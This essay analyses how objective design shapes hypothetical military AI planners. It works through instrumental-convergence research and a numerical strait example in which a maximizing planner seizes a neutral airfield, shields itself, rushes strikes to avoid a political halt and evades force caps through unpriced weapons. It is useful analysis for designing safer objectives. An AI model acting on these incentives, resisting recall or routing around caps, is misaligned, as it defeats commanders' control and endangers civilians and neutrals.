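# Limited end states and satisficing objectives for military AI planners

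## Military end states and what an AI planner does with them

In military planning, an end state is the set of conditions that must hold for an operation to count as finished. Some end states are modest. For example, if the goal is for merchant ships to pass through a strait again, more bombing adds nothing to it once they can. A commander can also give an order with no finishing point, such as to destroy as much of an enemy's missile force as possible. Human staffs have long worked with both kinds of order, but the difference matters in a new way if some of the planning passes to an AI planner, a system that proposes or selects military courses of action to meet an objective people have given it.

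AI safety research raises the concern that a system pursuing a goal single-mindedly may have reason to gather resources, protect its freedom of action and resist interruption, almost whatever the goal is. In a war, that could mean more force, more heavily secured positions and a greater risk of escalation. A goal that the system can complete seems a natural remedy, but how much it helps depends on five parts of the planner that are easy to confuse: the goal itself, the value placed on spare resources, the rule for choosing among plans, the expected behaviour of the enemy and the test for being finished.

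### The vocabulary of US doctrine

The standard American terms come from the December 2020 edition of *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual. It defines joint planning as working out how to use military capabilities (the means) in time and space (the ways) to achieve objectives (the ends) within an acceptable level of risk. The objective is the reason for the mission. The Joint Chiefs consider it the most important element of an operation's design and want planners to settle it first. The objective may be broad, or a military end state may define it.

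Termination criteria are more specific than the end state, and people use them to check whether the operation has reached it. They are the standards an operation must meet before it can conclude, and the President or the Secretary of Defense approves them. If the end state is free passage through a strait, a criterion might be thirty days in which ships cross without attack.

A course of action is one candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. A staff develops several, tests them in wargames, compares them and makes a recommendation to the commander, who approves one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect each option presented to senior leaders to come with its costs (including casualties), risks, timeline, required forces and probability of success.

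Commanders do not have to follow this doctrine mechanically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists JP 5-0 as the keystone document for joint planning and describes doctrine as official advice that ranks below the commander's judgment.

For an AI planner, it also matters whether an objective is limited or open-ended. An operation can fully reach a limited end state, after which more force adds nothing to the goal itself. An open-ended objective keeps gaining value as some quantity increases, such as the number of enemy forces destroyed. This distinction has little to do with the size of the war. A large country's surrender is an enormous aim, but an operation can fully achieve it. An order to sink as many patrol boats as possible may cover only a few miles of coast, yet it has no natural stopping point until the last boat is sunk.

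Orders can become open-ended when a staff specifies a measure of the means instead of the end. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name destruction, attrition and exhaustion as the basic mechanisms for defeating an armed enemy, but they define defeat by its result, one side's ability to impose the strategic outcome it seeks on an unwilling opponent. A planner that works with numbers needs something to count, and destroyed launchers, which contribute to that result, are much easier to count than the result itself.

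### A limited goal with a maximizing choice

A staff with a limited end state is still expected to choose the plan most likely to reach it. JP 5-0 directs staffs to recommend the acceptable course of action with the highest probability of accomplishing the mission. Elsewhere in the manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for a concept of operations with the highest likelihood of success. A staff that has found a plan with a 90 percent chance of success should therefore prefer an acceptable alternative with a 95 percent chance.

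Other parts of the manual are in tension with this. The Joint Chiefs want operations to attain the end state while expending as few personnel and other resources as possible, and they list economy of force, the judicious use and distribution of forces, among the principles of a campaign. In one passage they combine the two demands, asking commanders to "maximize the likelihood of success in the most efficient manner". But the plan most likely to succeed is often not the one that uses the fewest resources. Somebody has to decide how many aircraft or lives another percentage point in the probability of success is worth, and no single exchange rate could suit every mission.

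Doctrine leaves the trade-off between achieving an objective and limiting force to judgment, and JP 5-0 warns staffs against making the comparison of courses of action strictly mathematical. A human staff can fill in a scoring table and then decide that it leaves out something important. A program that ranks plans by score needs the trade-off expressed as a number. If its designers include no penalty for using force, the force each plan uses will not affect the ranking, even if the manual recommends economy.

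### What AI does on planning staffs now

Military headquarters already use AI systems, but in a narrower role than the word "planner" implies. Denzel (2026) describes one case in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. He is a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where the planning team used large language models to synthesize guidance, reframe problems, and draft and revise text during live work on a campaign plan. Most of that work ran on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a military software platform that gave the team access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The planners also experimented with Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies, including OpenAI.

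The most instructive episode came when the planners asked the models for a single framework for the command's purpose. U.S. Forces Japan handles military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time, and these duties have different measures of success. The models repeatedly produced tidy, defensible frameworks, but each failed in a different place, usually because it put one role below another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, and stop looking for a single framework.

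Denzel therefore warns against treating AI as a "planning optimizer". He argues that someone with authority sets priorities, and that better analysis cannot find them in the data. He worries that a balanced, well-organized plan from a machine lets a staff avoid that choice. An open-ended order carries nearly the opposite danger, that a system will push one quantity as high as it can. Both failures happen because nobody has decided what matters more than what, and by how much.

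This is one officer's experience at one headquarters, and his views are his own. It does show that authority stayed with the commander, who made the decisions after the models produced drafts and the planners criticized them. An AI planner with authority to select a plan and order forces to carry it out is still hypothetical. Claims about its incentives concern a design that armed forces might adopt, so it makes sense to work out the effects of its objective beforehand.

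### A planner that adds its objectives together

Some training simulations can automate the choice among courses of action. *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors* (Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, 2023) describes software agents that control simulated military units, so that soldiers in training have realistic forces to fight against or alongside. An agent receives a mission order, anticipates what the opposing side may do and develops several courses of action. A human or automated decision maker then picks one for the simulation to execute.

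The first version of the planner combined nine objectives into a single number. In general form the calculation is

U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉,

where each s is a plan's score on one objective and each w is the weight of that objective. The developers chose the weights by hand for the situation, and the planner searched for the plans with the highest totals. This is the step that the doctrinal warning concerns: a set of judgments about priority becomes a sum.

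Tests on small problems showed that the effect of the weights is hard to predict. In one, a single unit had to cross a grid, and the planner gave equal weight to a short route, time spent under cover and time spent in the approach that the unit's orders prescribed. The shortest route took 15 moves. The thirty best-scoring routes all stayed close to it, and the first meaningfully different route, with 17 moves, ranked 987th. Distance had overridden the other two aims despite the equal weights. In another test, with four units to position, the plans with high weighted totals tended to bring more firepower to bear on the enemy and to give the friendly units poorer cover. These toy problems prove little about any fielded system, but any weighted sum can favour one aim over another, such as firepower over protection, more strongly than the person who set the weights intended.

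Kewley and colleagues add that experts cannot state the right weights in advance, because they revise their priorities after seeing what each set of priorities would lead to. Their newer version therefore postpones the weighting. It searches for plans on the Pareto front, the plans that no alternative can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. It then shows the decision maker the trade-offs among these plans, so the commander again faces the question of what to give up for what.

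In the simplest positioning problem tested, the planner had to place a unit on high ground and away from a friendly position, but separation beyond a set distance earned nothing. The distance objective was therefore limited, even though the planner was a maximizer. A large flat area lay beyond that distance, and every position in it scored the same, so a standard search algorithm kept only one point from it. The developers altered the algorithm to spread its choices across the area. Once an objective is fully met, the choice depends on another objective or a quirk of the search.

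### An illustration: reopening a strait

An invented case makes it possible to follow these effects in numbers. An enemy has closed a strait with missile launchers along the shore. An AI planner has 100 strike packages, each a group of aircraft that attack together, and its order is to reopen the strait. If it uses x packages, its success probability, which is its estimate of the chance that the plan brings about the end state, is

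P(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10),

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. With no packages the chance is zero. Each additional package removes about 9.5 percent of whatever chance of failure remains, so the chance of failure is 37 percent after ten packages, 14 percent after twenty and 5 percent after thirty.

The alternative order is open-ended and calls for destroying as many of the enemy's 400 launchers as possible. Each package destroys two launchers, so the planner would use all 100 packages and still have 200 launchers left to target.

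| Packages used (illustration) | Limited order: chance that the strait reopens | Open-ended order: launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.2% | 20 |
| 20 | 86.5% | 40 |
| 30 | 95.0% | 60 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 100 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 200 |

This deliberately simple example assumes that the enemy does not respond to the size of the attack, that everyone can see whether the strait is open, and that packages cost nothing and have no other use. Each assumption is false in a real war, and changing any one of them can change which plan ranks first.

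### Expected utility and convergent incentives

To compare plans with uncertain results, a planner must combine how good each outcome is with how likely it is. The standard way is to calculate expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Under the limited order in the illustration, let an open strait be worth 1 and a closed strait 0. A plan with twenty packages then has an expected utility of 0.865 × 1 + 0.135 × 0 = 0.865, which is its probability of success. The same holds for every plan, so a planner that maximizes expected utility for an all-or-nothing end state chooses the plan most likely to succeed, as doctrine prefers. Making the open strait worth 1,000 would multiply every score by 1,000 without changing the ranking. Under the open-ended order, the value is the number of launchers destroyed, so a plan with an even chance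 of destroying 30 or 50 has an expected utility of 40, the same as a plan certain to destroy 40.

Convergent incentives are reasons to acquire resources, keep options open and avoid being stopped that arise under many different final goals. Tanker aircraft, a forward air base and secure communications would help to reopen the strait, but also to destroy launchers or evacuate an embassy. A planner can therefore score a plan higher for securing more tankers even if it doesn't value tankers for their own sake. Similarly, if a recall halfway through would lower the chance of success, and the score counts only success, a plan that is harder to recall can outrank one that is easier to recall.

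Human planners have a mild form of this incentive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have them check that a plan does not close off future options, and the Chiefs' definition of military risk covers the ability to achieve future objectives as well as current ones. On a human staff, this caution is limited because others need the same aircraft and superiors can refuse requests. An AI planner's score includes those limits only if its designers add them, and the strength of the incentive then depends on how much one more tanker or strike package adds to the score.

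## Why open-ended aims reward ever more force

Under the open-ended order in the strait illustration, the planner uses all 100 strike packages and leaves 200 of the 400 launchers standing. Each additional package would destroy two more launchers and add as much to the score as the first did, until the targets ran out at the 200th package. Under the limited order, a 101st package would raise the chance of reopening the strait by only about 0.0004 of a percentage point.

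### Four incentives in the illustration

Because an additional package is always worth something, the planner has a reason to acquire more. Suppose a neutral neighbour has an airfield near the strait. Ten packages could help seize it and then return to the campaign, and 20 more could then fly from it. The planner would then have 120 packages and destroy 240 launchers, 40 more than before.

The seizure doesn't have to be safe either. If failure would cost the planner the ten packages, it would be left with 90 and could destroy 180 launchers. With a probability p that the seizure succeeds, the expected score is

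240p + 180(1 − p),

which is more than 200 whenever p is above one third. The planner would rank the seizure above leaving the neighbour alone even if it expected to fail three times in five.

The incentive to protect forces works the same way. Suppose enemy missiles would destroy 20 of the planner's 100 packages on the ground, and that holding back five for defence would prevent this. The planner could then send 95 packages and destroy 190 launchers, instead of sending 80 and destroying 160. If the campaign would stop when the planner went offline, the same arithmetic would favour defending its own computers and communications.

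The possibility of a halt also lowers the expected number of launchers destroyed. Suppose a campaign is planned for ten days with ten packages a day, and there is a one-in-four chance that political leaders stop it after the sixth day. A halt would leave 40 packages unused and 80 launchers standing, so the expected loss is 20 launchers. A plan that rushes every strike into the first six days, or one that makes the aircraft harder to recall, therefore scores higher as long as the change itself leaves fewer than 20 additional launchers standing.

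A planner has an incentive to widen the target list when launchers become scarce or hard to hit. With 230 packages, it would have 30 left over after destroying all 400 launchers. If the planner also helps decide what belongs to the enemy's missile force, it can score higher by including fuel trucks, repair shops or factories. An order to destroy "as much of the missile force as possible" allows this expansion, which a fixed list of 400 launchers would prevent.

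### The general argument and its premises

Two papers gave the general argument its present form. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. His standard example is a paperclip-making system that turns as much matter as it can into paperclips.

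The argument begins with a system that ranks plans by how well they serve its goal and picks the best. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) assume a system that does this perfectly. They concede that real programs can only approximate it, so their model can't predict when a particular system would start to behave this way. The planner in the illustration is designed to maximize, as was the first simulation planner that Kewley and colleagues described.

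The next premise is that resources, continued operation and freedom of action help with a wide range of goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds this plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list, but warns that a loose definition of "power" can make the claim trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is valuable by definition, as is anything else that could be useful and requires no sacrifice.

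A third premise is that the benefits of acquiring resources outweigh the drawbacks. Without it, showing that resources would be useful to a system doesn't show that the system will pursue them. Gallow thinks informal versions of the argument often skip this step. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to hoard resources, since doing so would delay the milk. But a planner ordered to destroy as many launchers as possible, with no deadline, could spend months gathering aircraft before its first strike without lowering its score, provided that the launchers stayed where they were.

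The last premise is that the system's objective contains no strong enough reason to spare whoever holds the resources now.

### Taking resources from places the score ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this last step into a theorem. Their model divides the world into n regions. The agent can act in each of them using resources from a common pool, and some actions add to the pool. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

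U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's term. In the illustration, the agent is indifferent to the neutral neighbour because only launchers count.

The theorem concerns cheap lunches, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a series of actions in one region that may tie up resources for a while but returns them all and yields something extra. A successful seizure of the airfield is a cheap lunch because the ten packages come back and 20 more become available. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without any resources from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply what the agent needs to do better than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from the region achieves at most u elsewhere, a strategy that uses the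 cheap lunch achieves more, and the region's own term is the same in both cases. In the illustration, u is 200 launchers and the seizure makes 240 possible.

The result still holds if the agent's score depends slightly on what happens in the region. Let Δ be the largest difference events there can make to the score. The agent still takes the resources if they let it achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere. Suppose the designers penalize violating the neighbour's territory by the equivalent of 30 launchers. The seizure gains 40, so the planner still chooses it. A penalty of 50 would deter the planner only until it found an airfield that could support 30 extra packages.

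The agent in the model can also cooperate. It trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, so a planner that could rent the airfield cheaply would do so, but it would behave well only while the rent stayed low enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example much like the launcher count. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others and one region given no weight. If at least m bits elsewhere start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the unweighted region, or all but one. The agent strips that region because it still has 0s to turn into 1s in the others, just as the strike planner has 200 launchers left. Even if the region is given some weight, the agent turns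 some of its bits into 1s and burns the rest.

The theorem supports some of the four incentives better than others. It applies directly to acquiring forces. But as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, their model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely, because it places the agent outside the world it acts on. The incentives to protect the planner and resist a halt therefore rest more on arithmetic like that in the illustration. The model also covers other agents only if the planner can predict the results of its actions toward them, which is a strong assumption to make about an enemy.

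### What follows when the goal is unknown

Much of the recent debate is about whether an agent would seek power if nobody knew its goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a randomly drawn goal, with no outcome favoured in advance. His model has no regions or resource rules. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

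Tarsney's random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers every lottery another position does, plus others. If the added lotteries widen the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing.

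Most actions open some possibilities and close others, so few real choices are this clear. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25 percent, leaving each of the others at about 8 percent. An agent with one disaster to avoid would prefer the first position, while an agent that wants one particular result would prefer the second.

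He concludes that the thesis has "a non-trivial grain of truth" but may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where bids for more power are risky. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Power as he defines it need not come at others' expense, but he thinks it plausibly does in part when agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other. Opponents in a war are one example.

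Gallow also draws goals at random but finds less bias in what the agent chooses. In a one-off decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of decisions, it is biased toward acts that leave less to chance and toward acts that allow more choices later. In many decisions it also leans toward keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources. In one of his examples, the agent is more likely to play Russian roulette than to take a safe exit, because each round it survives gives it another choice.

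These are biases, not guarantees. Gallow points out that a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

Much of the difference between Tarsney and Gallow comes from what they let an agent care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care how they get there, so an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to fight humanity. Gallow also assumes that how much an agent likes one outcome is no evidence of how much it likes another, which is hard to accept when the two outcomes differ only in a small detail.

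A written order removes much of this uncertainty because it states the goal, so there is no need to guess at it by sampling. The launcher count gives 240 destroyed launchers the same score wherever the aircraft came from, so it is one of Tarsney's outcome-only goals. The uncertainty returns if the planner is a trained system whose working goal differs from its order.

The debate about shutdown has followed a similar course. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues considered all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. Most shuffles favour keeping more states within reach, and so favour avoiding shutdown, which is a single state with no way out in their model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the result depends on how shutdown is modelled. If it is instead a large network of harmless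 states, where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave, most shuffles favour entering it. He adds that an agent's behaviour under shuffled rewards reveals little about its behaviour under its actual rewards. This is a serious objection to predictions about unknown systems, but it doesn't apply to the strike planner, which has reason to avoid a halt because a halt would leave 80 launchers standing.

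### How much power the planner would seek

Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

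Whether a planner takes moral reasons into account depends on how it is built. Thorstad notes that language models show a good grasp of such reasons. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But one answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do over a long task. And a program that ranks strike plans by launchers destroyed will ignore moral reasons unless its designers include them in the score.

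Thorstad's distinction is useful even when the stakes are far below catastrophe. Commanders want a planner to ask for more tankers when the mission needs them, but not to seize a neutral airfield for a slightly better result. Both actions come from the same incentive, but they differ in how much the planner will risk or spend to get more. Under the open-ended order, that amount never falls, so the planner would accept the same risk for 20 more packages whether it already had 20 or 150. A limited end state is meant to make each addition worth less as success becomes more likely, until the next one no longer justifies its risks.

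Subtracting points in the planner's objective for each package used does little to moderate an open-ended aim. Suppose each launcher in the illustration is worth one point, so that each package earns two. With a penalty of 1.9 points per package, each one still brings a net gain of 0.1, and the planner uses all 100. With a penalty of 2.1 points, each one brings a net loss, and the planner uses none. No fixed penalty per package makes 30 packages the best choice, because the 31st is worth exactly as much as the 30th.

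### The body count in Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam shows how a similar measure affected a human organization. General William Westmoreland, who led the US command there from 1964 to 1968, had no front line by which to judge progress, so his headquarters relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, American officials gave him until the end of the year to start inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could field new soldiers. This threshold became known as the crossover point.

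This threshold applied to the rate of killing, so reaching it would not end the war, even though it looks like a limited aim. US forces would have to keep up that rate until the leadership in Hanoi gave in. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. He was then asking for up to 200,000 more troops, beyond the 470,000 already planned. Johnson asked whether the enemy could also add divisions, and where it would end.

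The body count also affected how units behaved, because commanders competed over it and their careers could depend on it. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 percent thought it a valid measure of progress, and 61 percent said that units often inflated it. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that there may have been between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. The target list had widened in practice, because a dead civilian could raise a unit's total as much as a dead soldier.

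The scale of the distortion is uncertain. The Defense Department reported about 950,000 enemy dead from 1965 to 1974. In *America in Vietnam* (1978), Guenter Lewy reduced this to about 444,000 to account for inflated reports and civilians counted as soldiers.

Historians also disagree about how far the body count drove the war. Lewis Sorley, in *Westmoreland* (2011), treats attrition as Westmoreland's strategy and the body count as his measure of success. Gregory Daddis disputes this in *Westmoreland's War* (2014), arguing that the strategy also included securing the countryside and building up South Vietnam's army. In his earlier *No Sure Victory* (2011), he describes a command that collected enormous amounts of data without knowing which of it mattered. Nick Turse, in *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013), traces widespread killing of civilians to policy and to the pressure for high body counts,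 whereas Lewy regards atrocities as departures from policy.

If Daddis is right, the body count did damage even though it competed with many other measures and aims. A planner whose only objective was a count of launchers would have no other measure or aim to weigh against that count.

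## Why a limited end state does not by itself make a planner stop

An order to reopen a strait gives the planner no count to increase. But the planner must choose a plan before it knows the result. If an open strait is worth 1 and a closed strait is worth 0, it therefore ranks plans by their probability of success.

In the illustration, that probability keeps rising with force. Thirty packages give 95 percent, 46 give 99 percent, 69 give 99.9 percent and 92 give 99.99 percent. The chance of failure is e^(−x/10), so cutting it to a tenth always takes another 10 ln 10 packages, or about 23. Each additional "nine" adds only a tenth as much to the probability of success as the one before, but the objective does not yet penalize using packages, so the planner uses all 100, as it would under the open-ended order.

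### The single pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives this argument in a general form. Its example is a system with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the system still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. According to the entry, such a system would use up all the energy in the universe if it could always improve its prospects slightly by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made it even slightly more likely that at least one car was pink, that would be the best plan.

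The condition holds in the illustration up to the limit of 100 packages, but it may not hold in a real war. More aircraft might get in each other's way or provoke the enemy, and beyond some point additional force could make success less likely. A planner with a limited end state therefore may not use everything it has, but the end state alone doesn't give it a point at which to stop. If it stops early, it does so because of the effects of additional force or because its objective counts something besides the end state.

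Between 69 and 100 packages, the success probability rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the likely error in any staff's estimate. A human planner would treat those plans as equal, but a program that maximizes will not unless its designers make it round its estimates. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would give every plan with more than 76 packages a score of 100 percent. The program would then have no reason to prefer either 77 packages or 100, so the choice would depend on a quirk of its search, as it did in the positioning problem that Kewley and colleagues tested.

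### A price on force

The limited end state does make the planner much easier to stop. A 101st package would add so little that even a tiny cost would outweigh it. Let c be the price on force, which the planner's own objective subtracts for each package it uses. The score of a plan with x packages is then

S(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10) − cx.

A little more force raises the success probability at a rate of (1/10)e^(−x/10) per package, which falls as x grows. It raises the cost at the constant rate c. The planner gains by adding packages as long as the first rate is higher, and it stops where the two are equal:

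(1/10)e^(−x\*/10) = c.

Multiplying by 10 and taking logarithms gives the stopping point,

x\* = 10 ln(1/(10c)).

With a penalty of 0.005 per package, the planner stops at 30 packages. That plan scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, whereas using all 100 packages would score about 0.50. If the penalty is 0.1 or more, the planner sends nothing, because even the first package adds less to the score than the penalty subtracts.

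| Price per package (illustration) | Packages used | Chance that the strait stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 46 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 69 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 92 | 0.01% |

The chance of failure when the planner stops is always ten times the penalty per package, so whoever sets the penalty also decides how much risk of failure to accept. Small errors in the penalty do little harm. Halving it adds about seven packages, and even a tenfold error adds or removes only 23.

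However, the penalty on force matters only relative to the value of the goal. When force carried no penalty, valuing the open strait at 1,000 instead of 1 changed nothing. With a penalty, that change has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 1,000. If a commander calls the strait vital and the staff sets its value at 1,000 but leaves the penalty at 0.005, the planner will use 99 packages.

The open-ended planner, by contrast, uses either all 100 packages or none when the penalty per package is constant. Designers could make it stop partway with a penalty per package that rises as it uses more force. If each package earns two points, for example, a total penalty of x²/30 points for x packages would make 30 the best number.

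Even then, the two planners would respond differently to better weapons. If each package became twice as effective, the open-ended planner, now gaining four points per package, would increase its attack from 30 packages to 60. The limited planner, still penalized 0.005 per package, would cut its attack from 30 to 18 and have a better chance of success than before.

### Who sets the price

*Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) describes how European kings in the seventeenth century built up professional standing armies, which were costly to maintain and even costlier to replace. Because the kings were reluctant to lose these soldiers, they limited their wars to pitched battles. That restraint largely disappeared from the end of the eighteenth century, particularly in the Napoleonic wars, when states put all their resources into annihilating the enemy. An AI planner does not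 bear a war's losses or expenses, so the people who design or command it must specify any that it should take into account.

Military doctrine gives the commander most of this responsibility. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires staffs to test whether each course of action is acceptable, meaning that its likely achievements justify its expected drawbacks, including forces deployed, resources expended, casualties, collateral effects, societal impact and likely media reaction. Staffs adjust or reject a plan that fails the test. They then recommend the plan most likely to succeed among the remaining ones that fit the commander's attitude to risk and involve only drawbacks the commander will accept.

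A program that followed this procedure literally could still use far too much force. If each package carries a penalty of 0.005, the plan with all 100 packages passes the acceptability test, because near-certain success is worth about 1 and the total penalty is 0.5. The program would then recommend this plan over the one with 30 packages because it is more likely to succeed. The test compares only totals, so it doesn't show that the last 70 packages add 0.35 in penalties and only 0.05 in value. A human staff would probably notice this, but a program needs to compare the penalty for each additional package with the value that package adds.

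A single penalty per package also leaves out most of NATO's list. It would penalize a strike on an empty stretch of coast as much as a strike beside a crowded port. Designers could add separate penalties for civilian deaths, losses on the planner's own side and damage to relations with neighbouring states. But for each one, someone would have to decide, for example, how many deaths a percentage point of success is worth, and Kewley and colleagues found that experts revise such priorities once they see the resulting plans.

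Designers could instead base the price on what the packages could accomplish elsewhere. Suppose the planner also had to reopen a second strait, equally valuable and difficult. It would send 50 packages to each, giving each a 99.3 percent chance of success, because moving a package from one to the other would lower the first strait's chance by more than it raised the second's. Using another package at one strait would lower the probability of success at the other by about 0.0007, and that loss acts as a price. But this price affects only how the planner divides the packages between the straits, and it still uses all 100.

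### What proportionality in the law of war limits

The law of war requires commanders to weigh harm against military advantage, but it does not set the missing numerical penalty for harm. Its rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In a survey of the law, the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* explains that this is not a mathematical balance. Extensive civilian harm is not necessarily excessive if the advantage is great enough, and lawyers assess a decision by what the attackers expected at the time.

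The rule is a poor limit on a planner's total effort for two reasons. First, it counts only civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects, not soldiers' lives, money or the risk of a wider war. Second, it applies to one attack at a time. An attack may consist of several strikes, but the Lieber Institute finds no basis in current law for adding up civilian harm across several attacks or a whole campaign and comparing the total with the campaign's overall advantage.

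Suppose the planner in the illustration expects one civilian death for every three packages, and its lawyers approve each attack separately. Using 100 packages instead of 30 would kill about 23 more civilians, by the planner's estimate, and raise the chance of success by five percentage points. The rule doesn't require anyone to compare those two figures.

A lawyer might still object to the later attacks, depending on how the planner describes their military advantage. If the advantage is two destroyed launchers, the hundredth strike package offers as much as the first. If the advantage is a better chance of reopening the strait, the hundredth package adds only about five millionths to that chance, which could hardly justify a single expected death. The second description has some legal support. The Lieber Institute gives the example of striking air defences to trick the enemy into moving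 its forces to the wrong place. The military advantage of those strikes is the deception, not the destruction of the air defences.

The law on when states may use force comes closer to limiting total force. A state acting in self-defence may use only the type and amount of force required to prevent an imminent armed attack or repel an ongoing one, and it must choose the least harmful feasible option. The Lieber Institute adds that states have wide discretion in judging what is feasible. Like the planner's order, the rule also doesn't specify how likely success must be, so "required" could mean enough force for a 95 percent chance of success or for 99.9 percent.

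Lubell and Cohen think current law leaves the overall harm of a conflict largely unregulated. Lawyers often apply the self-defence rules mainly to the first decision to fight, and it is unclear whether those rules cover wars between a state and a non-state group. Each attack can therefore be proportionate while the total harm becomes intolerable. Lubell and Cohen propose a principle of strategic proportionality, under which states would keep weighing the overall harm against their strategic objectives for as long as the conflict lasted. They present it as law that ought to exist, although they see its foundations in general legal principles and state practice. Under this principle, an AI planner would keep a running total of harm, and people would repeatedly decide whether the objective still justified it.

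### Hard caps and means nobody priced

A hard cap forbids the planner to exceed a fixed amount, so nobody has to find the right penalty per package. A cap of 30 packages stops both the open-ended planner and the limited one at 30, which no constant penalty can do. Commanders can also cap the damage done to the enemy. NATO's guidance on analysing an opponent's strengths gives the example that an enemy army must not lose more than 50 percent of its armour and artillery units, so that the region remains stable after the war. NATO wants planners to reflect such conditions in the rules of engagement, the directives that govern when and how troops may use force.

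A maximizing planner will use all of a generous cap if nothing else in its objective penalizes sending packages. If the commander permits 60 packages to leave a margin for bad luck, the planner sends 60 even when its forecast includes no bad luck. A tight cap can prevent the planner from adapting. If the launchers turn out to be so well hidden that each package is half as effective as expected, a cap of 30 lowers the chance of success to 78 percent. A planner with a penalty of 0.005 per package instead of a cap would increase its force to 46 and have a 90 percent chance.

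A cap also gives the planner a reason to evade it, but the strength of that reason depends on the goal. For the limited planner, one more package raises the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points at a cap of 30 and 0.025 points at a cap of 60, so the planner has little to gain from evading a generous cap. For the open-ended planner, one more package is worth two launchers at any cap, so it has as much reason to evade a generous cap as a tight one.

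Penalties and caps restrain only what the designers thought to count. If a cap counts packages but the planner decides how many aircraft each one contains, the planner can make the packages larger. Or suppose the designers deducted 0.005 from the planner's score for each package but forgot about 200 coastal missiles, each half as effective as a package. The planner would fire all 200 missiles and send no packages, which would give it a 99.995 percent chance of success with no deduction. The plan would use force equivalent to 100 packages, more than three times what the designers intended, but its score would make it look extremely economical. The planner could do this without being hostile or deceptive. The same could happen with cyberattacks, naval mines, an ally's forces or the neutral neighbour's airfield.

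### Low-impact objectives and their extremes

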